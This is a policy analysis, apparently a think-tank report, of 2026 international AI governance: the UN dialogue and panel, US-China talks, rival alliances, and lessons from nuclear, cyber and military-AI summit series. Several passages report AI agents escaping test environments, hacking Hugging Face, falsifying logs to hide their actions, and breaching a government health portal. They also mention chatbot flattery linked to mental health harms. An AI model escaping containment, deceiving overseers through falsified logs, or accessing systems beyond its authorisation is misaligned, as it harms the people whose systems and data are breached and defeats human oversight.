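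Many developing states asked for resources before rules. Indonesia's minister called her position "capacity before compliance" and asked for access to computing power, AI in local languages and new financing. Chad wanted help suited to countries with modest infrastructure. Rwanda's minister complained that a handful of wealthy countries hold over half of the world's data centres. She also said that different rules in every market slow African companies down, which gave her a reason to want common rules. Thailand offered itself as a place to test AI governance.

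Indonesia's position is also a kind of scepticism, but a negotiable one, because the government says it will comply once it has the capacity. Guterres promised to propose a global AI fund, which could pay for part of that capacity. But according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026), Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said it was too early to discuss figures.

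### The panel's report

The panel did more than most delegates to put frontier risk before the meeting. It published its preliminary report about a week earlier, less than five months after the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in the United Nations' *AI Governance*.

The report finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling these agents lag behind. It also links chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users to severe mental health harms. Its main argument is that policymakers need evidence, but may be too late to act if they wait until the evidence is clear.

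The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its work. Leaving them out gives sceptical governments less to object to, but it also lets governments praise the science without taking a position on any specific policy or changing what they do.

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report. Participants at the Brookings discussion saw growing agreement between the two reports on biosecurity and other dangers. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had led each report. The panel's advantage is that the Assembly approved its members, who come from every UN region. Governments that felt left out of Bletchley Park may therefore find the panel easier to trust.

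The panel's independence is still open to question. Britain voted for the panel but asked its members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press during the Geneva week that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence.

The panel can work quickly, however. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published an account of the incident in September, just as the General Assembly opened, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

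### Frontier risk reaches the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 France, as president of the Security Council, held a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Because the Council deals with threats to international peace, France argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. This was quite a change for France, whose own summit had sidelined such risks nineteen months earlier.

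The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the Council about the technology they were building. Washington can dismiss a UN official or a European minister as someone who wants to regulate American companies, but it is harder to dismiss the people who run those companies that way. Both men have commercial interests in what governments decide, though, and the Council had no independent way to check what they said.

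Their warnings did not change the American position that day. Kratsios, speaking for the United States as he had in New Delhi, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

Even so, the briefing was useful. Kratsios is much more senior than the adviser Washington had sent to Geneva, and he objected to where the talks might lead rather than to the talks themselves. The United States can veto the Council's substantive decisions, so it may be more comfortable there than in the Assembly. The veto also makes the Council unlikely to adopt anything on AI that Washington dislikes, but a briefing avoids that problem because it requires no vote.

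South Korea had also presided over a Council debate on AI in September 2025. Two former summit hosts have therefore raised the subject with the great powers without organising another summit. This option depends on a willing country holding the presidency, which changes every month.

### Half full, or merely abstract?

Several participants at the Brookings discussion saw the Geneva meeting as a partial success. They liked that the panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. More than one thought developing countries had gained their first real chance to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see a clear way forward. Brookings did not name the speakers, so readers cannot tell whether those who praised the dialogue had helped to organise it.

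It is fairer to judge the dialogue by what outside experts wanted beforehand. In January 2026 the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six outcomes, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and a way to make different countries' rules work together. It warned against "two days of scripted national statements". Parts of the Geneva meeting came close to that. On the second afternoon ministers were still working through the first day's list of speakers, and the chair reminded them that they could email their statements. But the meeting also included panel discussions with companies and civil society groups. The Center had also allowed two dialogues to achieve its six outcomes.

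The co-chairs' September conclusions seem to strengthen the charge of abstraction. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", and hardly any government would dispute the first two. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these are that AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging implications, and that countries have unequal access to the skills and infrastructure they need.

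UN agencies did take a practical step on capacity-building by launching an expanded online catalogue of their AI projects, training courses and fellowships. UNESCO's representative told the meeting that only 87 of 623 capacity-building initiatives involved more than one UN body, which suggests that better coordination could help even without new money.

On balance, the optimists have a good case for the panel and a weaker one for the dialogue. High attendance is a poor measure of the dialogue's success, because every state is entitled to attend and none is asked to commit to anything. The UN has shown that it can hold the discussion, but there is not yet evidence that governments will do anything differently because of it.

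### What renewal would take

The second dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha, South Korea's ambassador. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold consultations in which governments agree on the "common understandings".

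At this point the sceptics regain some influence, because the resolution does not say how many governments have to agree. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, the United States can demand a weaker text or block agreement altogether. If they go ahead without Washington, they will have an agreement on AI governance that the leading AI power rejects. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how the inclusiveness that makes the forum legitimate also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The Center expects the months between the two meetings to be decisive. Protecting children, one of the most prominent themes in Geneva, looks like the easiest place to start, and it would fit the American interest in "real-world harms".

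The common understandings then go to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, where the General Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue. The resolution assigns this review to the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues place it alongside the May meeting. On the resolution's schedule, supporters would have some time after the second dialogue to build a majority.

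Supporters probably have the votes to keep the dialogue going. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. More than 500 written submissions asked for the dialogue to continue after Geneva, but that is only about a third of the total, and people who write to a forum are more likely to want it to survive. Supporters also need to find money and staff, and they will have to do so without Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026.

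The resolution says only that the Assembly "may" consider the matter, so the dialogue could also end without anyone voting against it. If it did, the panel's members would remain in office until February 2029 but have no dialogue at which to present their annual report.

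## Talks and alliances that Washington and Beijing prefer

The United States and China could both manage without the UN dialogue and the AI summits. In May 2026 they agreed to discuss AI with each other, and each has set up a group of partner countries. Warning either country that staying away will isolate it is therefore a fairly weak threat.

### One meeting in Geneva

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from the risks of AI into politics and trade. Ryan Hass, a former American official, called the meeting "shambolic"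 on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

No second round followed. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the channel did not survive the change of president, mainly because generalists ran it rather than institutions with technical expertise and authority over frontier models. This conflicts with MacCarthy and Schonander's account of the American team's technical expertise. The change of president can't be the whole explanation, because Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva. Presumably neither side had got enough out of the first meeting to press for another.

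Meeting in Lima later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was modest, since neither side's policy depended on the other's promise. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two governments had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

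### The agreement to resume

After President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. A month later Washington had not issued an equivalent statement, so Beijing was keener to publicise the talks at that stage.

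Diplomats ran the Geneva meeting, but trade negotiators led this time. Fudan University in Shanghai considered this practical because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. It also expected the talks to focus more on export controls as a result. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls out of the talks so that neither government could use AI safety to bargain over chips.

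The trade teams, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September. They "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which gives no further details. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but it was only the first under Trump.

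### An incident channel without instructions

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Late on 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a separate channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to replace "AI" with Trump's term "super intelligence", but in Chinese accounts of later meetings Xi still talks about artificial intelligence.

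CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the incident channel. But the White House did not explain what would count as an incident, what each side would tell the other or which agencies would run it. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

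Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could be used, each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other and probably hire technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

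On 10 November, Bessent described a wider purpose for the dialogue, which he expected to include exchanging methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would give China some of the technical contact it misses by not belonging to the network of AI safety institutes.

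It is unclear who would carry out the exchanges. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. In Washington, the best model testers worked at the Commerce Department's institute, which has no regulatory power, while Bessent has the president's authority but few staff working on AI. Several Chinese ministries deal with AI, but Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. The American agency with the most relevant experience may be the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024.

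Experts also disagree about what the talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for activities such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas ask too much of countries that barely trust each other. They recommend that each side regularly share its methods and decide for itself what to adopt. Their version is the most likely to last, because a government can keep attending without conceding anything. The Geneva experience suggests, though, that a meeting with so little at stake may also be easy to abandon.

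### What Trump said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips. Washington had also tightened its chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and China went ahead with the meeting both times.

At the APEC meeting, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to be careful". According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, he added that his government would not allow such regulation.

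On the same day, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to prevent safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

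Trump went further after returning home, announcing on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided that these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

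These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump's main objection is to who makes the rules. Other countries can outvote the United States in the UN General Assembly, but it can reject any term in a negotiation with China. The speech went further, though, because "anything to control or stifle" the technology would include a bilateral rule. KJZZ treated the guardrails as a new position for Trump and mentioned that he had just replaced the White House's cyber director because of growing technology outages. He may have been changing his mind, or the speech may have been broader than his policy.

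The most specific claim from Shenzhen is about military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second part doesn't quite match the first, because it would leave minor actions to machines. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Xi's published remarks were about human control of AI in general. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The reported agreement covers more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence for it.

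It is doubtful whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue has met under that name. The White House had promised the "next" meeting by November, which implies it counted the New York talks as the first. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, but accounts of that summit describe a conversation between the presidents and their aides rather than a session of AI officials. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle there, so they will have to divide their attention between trade and AI.

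### Why the talks came back

MacCarthy and Schonander identify a new AI model, Claude Mythos, as the turning point. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model, which had found previously unknown software flaws, and said it would not offer it to the public. It let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use the model to strengthen their defences, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The Beijing summit came five weeks later. Bessent's talk of keeping models away from non-state actors fits this explanation, and China had an obvious interest in learning about a capability it could not examine. But this is the judgement of two outside analysts, and neither government has confirmed it.

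Discussions of these talks and alliances often mention the AI incidents of summer 2026. VOA reported that the July attack on Hugging Face involved nearly 700 agents, which tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Agents also entered several American government websites.

These incidents may well explain why a general promise to talk became a plan for an incident channel, but they cannot have revived the talks, which Trump and Xi agreed to resume in May, before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Triolo also thought that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country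 was a likely reason to use the channel. This is decent circumstantial evidence for the link, though Bessent named a type of risk rather than a particular incident.

Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators preferred another explanation, that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the global AI race after China signed up 28 partner nations in Shanghai on 17 July. The dates are a problem for this explanation too, because the Americans had accepted a meeting in principle before the signing. At most, the signing could have made them more eager to hold it.

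The schedule of presidential meetings probably also helped. Hass argued that the presidents would not have announced AI talks in May, knowing they would meet again in September, unless they expected some progress by then. The 2024 talks were not supported by a similar series of meetings.

### The experts who kept meeting

Unofficial talks continued during the gap between the two official attempts. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. It is a Track II dialogue, meaning the participants are former officials and experts who do not represent their governments. They can explore ideas that neither government is ready to propose, and both governments can deny responsibility for the results.

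R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, said the dialogue rested on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. The Chinese participants shared American worries about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving faster than the government could follow. Hass found progress "very jagged" and thought some meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

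Both men have an interest in presenting the dialogue as worthwhile, though neither claimed that it had brought the governments back together. Still, the dialogue is an easy precaution against one danger raised in the continuity argument, that people lose their contacts when an official forum stops. It cannot replace official talks, because the experts have no power to warn the other country of an attack or to stop one.

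### China's organisation and America's alliance

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times' figure of 28 probably leaves out China. Chinese officials tentatively plan to put the headquarters in Shanghai.

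China offers to help members build their own AI industries and narrow what it calls the "intelligence gap". It also presents the organisation as open to everyone rather than exclusive. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security governance. This offer appeals to governments that asked at the UN for resources to come before rules.

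Participants in a Brookings discussion noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also thought that China had helped poorer countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Those countries can download the models without joining the organisation, which makes the benefits of membership harder to see. But the discussion took place within a week of the signing, when it was too early to expect much from the organisation.

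The State Department launched Pax Silica, the American alliance for protecting technology supply chains, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there in favour of AI and economic growth.

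Members can expect closer commercial ties with the United States and some money. The State Department is offering three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. One aim is a digital system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals by certifying their origin, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. Several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned whether this was enough for such an ambitious project and complained that it had no public plan.

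Many signatories put more value on a guarantee that they can keep using the best American models. On 12 June, two weeks before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its latest models, and the company took Claude Fable 5 off the market. Washington has since lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limits the more powerful Mythos 5 to approved American users. A government that depends on these models may care much more about staying on good terms with Washington than about what other countries think if it skips a summit.

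Neither group was set up mainly to deal with the dangers of frontier AI. They compete with the summits for ministers' time and the loyalty of smaller states, but so far they have not taken over the summits' original job.

### The G7 brings in the companies

The United States can also discuss AI without China at the G7. France hosted the group's 2026 summit at Évian from 15 to 17 June and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as partner countries.

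The leaders' clearest results on AI concerned children. They called for AI systems to suit the user's age, for example by changing how a chatbot talks to a child, and for coordinated action against AI-generated images of sexual abuse. They also discussed sharing information about incidents. Officials had updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process in May, but the leaders did not mention the process in their final texts. So the technical work continued with little political attention, as it had at the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi.

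MacCarthy and Schonander report that participants also raised the idea of an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. This could suit Washington better than the UN, since the United States would choose the members and presumably exclude China.

### Would a deal between two powers help everyone else?

The hopeful view is that wider forums cannot achieve much until the United States and China agree on something. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted in July that the UN General Assembly would produce substantive results unless the two powers first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander think the bilateral talks could eventually grow into a network of technical officials from many countries, as long as it does not regulate anyone. If the two powers had already agreed on a threshold for reporting incidents,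 a summit host could also propose it to everyone else.

Trump's remarks suggest a less welcome outcome, in which the United States and China make decisions that the other 191 UN members mostly have to live with. He described guardrails made by "the two of us" and presented the two countries as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead. Some participants at Brookings also worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

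There is little evidence for either effect yet. The United States did not become friendlier to wider forums after the May agreement, since it sent only an adviser to the UN dialogue in July and its president attacked global regulation in November. But it did not withdraw from them either. The week Xi came to Washington, Kratsios argued at the Security Council against global governance of AI. China has pursued the bilateral talks, its own organisation and the UN at the same time.

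Wider forums need some agreement between Washington and Beijing, but such an agreement would not necessarily be enough or replace the forums. Australia, for example, found an American company's AI agent in its health data portal, and nothing the two governments have announced would require either of them to warn Australia if this happened again.

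## Summit series on nuclear security, cyberspace and military AI

The AI summits are too new to show how such a series ends, but two older series have already finished. Governments met at four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016 and at five conferences on cyberspace between 2011 and 2017. Each meeting had a volunteer host, and none was held under a treaty. The REAIM summits on military AI work the same way and are still running, although the United States and China both declined to sign the latest text.

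### Guests who brought promises

President Obama started the nuclear security summits to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials for a nuclear bomb. In Prague in 2009, he had announced an effort to secure all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

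Every Nuclear Security Summit ended with a communiqué that all participants accepted. Its recommendations were voluntary and full of caveats, much like those in the AI declarations. Governments therefore added their own promises, known as "house gifts", such as returning weapons-usable material to the country that had supplied it, training security staff or tightening laws against smuggling. They reported on their progress at the next summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*.

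At the first summit, 29 of the 47 countries made such a pledge, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Keeping tabs on nuclear security commitments*. By the end of the series, all 53 participating countries had made at least one.

Governments chose their own pledges and could choose easy ones, so the pledges varied a lot in ambition. The White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) lists Canada as returning a large amount of spent highly enriched uranium fuel and Belgium as giving $300,000 to the nuclear security fund of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Australia was only "moving toward" ratifying a convention on nuclear terrorism, and Armenia listed a convention it had already ratified.

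From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises, or "gift baskets", on subjects such as the security of nuclear transport. A sceptical government could stay out of a basket without blocking it, and the others didn't have to weaken it to win that government over. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* notes that the Global Health Security Agenda, a forum on epidemics, later copied the idea.

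The obvious weakness of gift baskets is that the countries that matter most can stay out. After the 2014 summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that many countries with large amounts of nuclear material had not joined important baskets. India announced only in 2016 that it would join four, according to NDTV's *India to Join Nuclear Security Gift Baskets*.

Still, the nuclear summits produced measurable results. Georgia Today's *Russia Boycotts International Nuclear Security Summit* credits the first three with the removal of weapons-grade uranium from 12 countries. Some of that uranium would probably have been removed anyway, but officials have good reason to hurry when their leader must report progress by a set date. The nuclear hosts asked for those reports at the next summit. The commitments AI companies made in Seoul had a similar deadline, but France, which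 hosted the next AI summit in 2025, mostly did not ask for the results.

### Russia stays away

Russia took part in the first three nuclear security summits but stayed out of the preparations for the fourth. It missed a planning session in Washington in late October 2014, and on 5 November its foreign ministry said it saw no possibility of joining the preparations, according to *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* (Reif and Horner, 2014).

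Moscow gave several reasons over the next year and a half. The simplest came from Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, who said in January 2016 that the summits "have played their role" and had exhausted their political agenda, as quoted in Interfax's *Russia to take no part in Nuclear Security Summit in Washington* (2016).

The ministry also said in 2014 that the summit's final documents would set the agenda for the United Nations, the IAEA and Interpol, and called this unacceptable "outside interference", according to The News Nigeria (2014). Zakharova later described the summit's plans for these organisations as "instructions" by which a limited group of countries would impose its opinion, TASS's *Moscow slams organizers of fourth Nuclear Security Summit* reported. She wanted the IAEA to have the central role in coordinating nuclear security, according to MEMRI's *Russia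 Boycotts U.S.-Hosted Nuclear Security Summit*.

Russia also objected to who ran the meetings, accusing the United States of acting as "the main and privileged player". Johnson's Russia List's *Nuclear cooperation still key for Russia, despite boycott of U.S. summit* adds that Moscow disliked procedural rules that favoured the countries that had hosted earlier summits. A troika for the AI summits could draw the same complaint, because an arrangement that helps past hosts keep a series going can look to everyone else like an inner circle.

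The objection to "instructions" had some merit, because the 2016 summit did adopt five action plans for existing international bodies, and Zakharova had named five bodies. But those bodies kept their own procedures, and Russia had a say in them. Her claim that the agenda was exhausted is harder to accept, since there was still no global requirement for how well a country must protect its nuclear material.

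Russia's ministry did not list Ukraine among its reasons, but The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans Nuclear Summit Boycott* reports that a diplomat familiar with its thinking said the "changed political atmosphere" had contributed and that Moscow already had reservations at the summit in The Hague. Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, attended that summit in March 2014, within a week of Russia's annexation of Crimea, so the conflict alone did not keep him away. By October relations were much worse. Russia had probably been losing interest in an American project already, and the quarrel over Ukraine probably removed its diplomatic reason to keep taking part.

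### The White House answers

Some Americans hoped Russia would return to the nuclear summits. Gary Samore, who had advised Obama on nuclear proliferation, thought Moscow might reconsider by 2016 if there was a political settlement in Ukraine. There was no settlement, and the host of a nuclear summit could not bring one about.

The White House then argued that Russia was hurting only itself. "All they're doing is isolating themselves by not participating," Ben Rhodes, a senior official on the National Security Council, told reporters. But he also called the boycott "a serious concern", which weakened the argument, since the hosts would have had little to be concerned about if only Russia had suffered from it.

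The argument also came too late to persuade Moscow. The 2016 summit was the last, so a country that skipped it lost no influence over future summits. Rhodes was more likely explaining Russia's absence to journalists than trying to persuade Russia to attend.

Russia's boycott of the Washington summit evidently did not spread, since fifty-two countries and four organisations attended. But Russia had the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and the governments that attended could not secure Russian material on its behalf. De Luce and Standish (2016), in *U.S.-Russia Tensions Jeopardize Effort to Lock Down Loose Nukes*, called Russia's role in preventing nuclear terrorism indispensable.

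### An ending on purpose

Russia's withdrawal does not appear to have ended the nuclear security summits. In 2014, just after the summit in The Hague and months before Russia dropped out of the preparations, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was already writing about what would happen once the process ended in 2016. The series was Obama's project, and its last meeting fell in his last full year in office.

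The planned ending gave governments time to arrange what would follow. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action to Strengthen Global Nuclear Security Architecture*, a group of countries used one last gift basket to set up the Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which senior officials would consult regularly and coordinate their countries' efforts to keep their promises. The five action plans passed other work to the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol and two partnerships against nuclear and other weapons threats. The organisers saw these handovers as a way to avoid dropping the work altogether, though Russia considered them interference.

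It is harder to say what these arrangements have achieved. Consultations between officials leave much less of a record than uranium shipments, which can be counted, and nobody can easily tell whether a country improved its security because of them. The contact group keeps people in touch, but it has no summit where a president must report in person.

In the Stanley Center's *Descending From the Summit*, William Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, expected the voluntary pledges, progress reports and contact group to last. He also warned that nobody can "solve" nuclear security once and for all, and that the work would need leaders' attention and perhaps another summit, but a fifth summit has not been held.

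The nuclear series lapsed, in the sense used for the AI summits, but it ended by decision and with a plan. This was a much better ending than that of the cyberspace conferences.

### Five cyberspace conferences and no sixth

At the Munich Security Conference in 2011, William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, proposed an international meeting on "rules of the road" for cyberspace. Britain held it in London later that year. Further meetings took place in Budapest in 2012, Seoul in 2013 and The Hague in 2015. The series became known as the London Process and later as the Global Conference on Cyberspace.

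Like the AI summits, the Global Conference on Cyberspace depended on countries volunteering to host, and by the fifth meeting volunteers were running short. Mexico agreed to host but then said it could not. India took over, and IDSA's *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* described the process as "moribund" until it did. The meetings had also become less frequent, going from one a year to about one every two years. The AI summits are becoming less frequent too, but their next two hosts volunteered well in advance.

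A few countries do much of the hosting across all four series. South Korea has held a nuclear summit, a cyberspace conference, an AI summit and a REAIM summit. The Netherlands has hosted events in three of the series, and Britain and India in two each. Such governments gain considerable diplomatic attention from hosting, but there are few of them, and each has a limited number of ministers and a limited budget.

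The first two conferences mostly started the discussion. The third, in Seoul, produced a framework of principles for an open and secure cyberspace. At the fourth, in The Hague, participants launched the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which brings together countries that need help with cyber security and those that can offer it.

Global Partners Digital (2017), a human rights group, lists three outcomes of the New Delhi meeting in November 2017: a proposal for a digital platform for sharing knowledge, a GFCE communiqué on training and assistance, and an appeal from a separate commission to protect the "public core" of the internet, the basic systems that everyone relies on. The group also called the lack of progress on common norms for cyberspace a missed opportunity, because Hague had originally asked for agreement on them. The Indian hosts had talked mainly about their own digital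 programmes.

An official of ICANN, the body that manages internet addresses, thought the 2017 conference in New Delhi was well attended and credited it with bringing companies and civil society into the discussions (Kamel, 2017, *ICANN Participation in Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*). Good attendance turned out to be a poor guide to whether there would be another conference.

### The people who wanted another meeting

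Most public persuasion in this series came from outside government. Before the New Delhi conference, *A Policy Maker's Guide to the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017), by the digital rights group Access Now, urged the Indian chair to put users at the centre of cyber security policy and to make that policy openly. Afterwards, Chinmayi Arun of National Law University Delhi said that the preparations had at some stage stopped being inclusive, according to Digital Watch's *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*.

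She was speaking in December 2017 at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. In the session's transcript, *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, the moderator called those present "quite a small group" and asked them to think about what they would like the next conference to look like. They had reasonable ideas about inclusion, but none of them could offer to host. Only governments could do that, and none volunteered.

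No one seems to have announced that the series was over or officially explained why. The most likely cause is the shortage of hosts, which had nearly ended the series once already. The disappointing fifth meeting probably made hosting less attractive.

Competition from the UN may also have played a part. In December 2018 the General Assembly set up a working group on cyber security that every member state could join. But this is at best a partial explanation, because UN experts had been discussing norms since before the London conference, and their talks had coexisted with the conferences for years. The UN now has a permanent body for the subject, the Global Mechanism, which governments agreed on in 2025, but moving the subject to the UN has settled little beyond where governments discuss it. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that Russia has been pushing there for a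 binding treaty based on national sovereignty, while France and Ukraine accuse it of acting in bad faith.

The GFCE outlasted the conferences it came from. It now has its own foundation and a regional centre for Southeast Asia, and in December 2025 it presented a plan for 2025 to 2027, according to GFCE's *India will host fifth GCCS in 2017*, a page that also carries its recent news. It gives its members practical help and doesn't need a government to rescue it every two years. But it was never meant to set rules for behaviour in cyberspace. Governments kept this useful, uncontroversial by-product and gave up the forum for the harder question of what those rules should be.

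### Military AI and the missing signatures

REAIM (2026), the text from the latest summit on military AI, describes REAIM as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative", meaning that companies, researchers and campaigners attend alongside ministers and officers. REAIM's texts are non-binding.

| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | – | Nearly 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
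| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The endorsement figures for the first two summits come from Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026), and other counts differ by a few states. The attendance figure for Seoul comes from Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024); there is no comparable figure for The Hague. For attendance at A Coruña, Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) gives 85 countries and ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (2026) gives 80.

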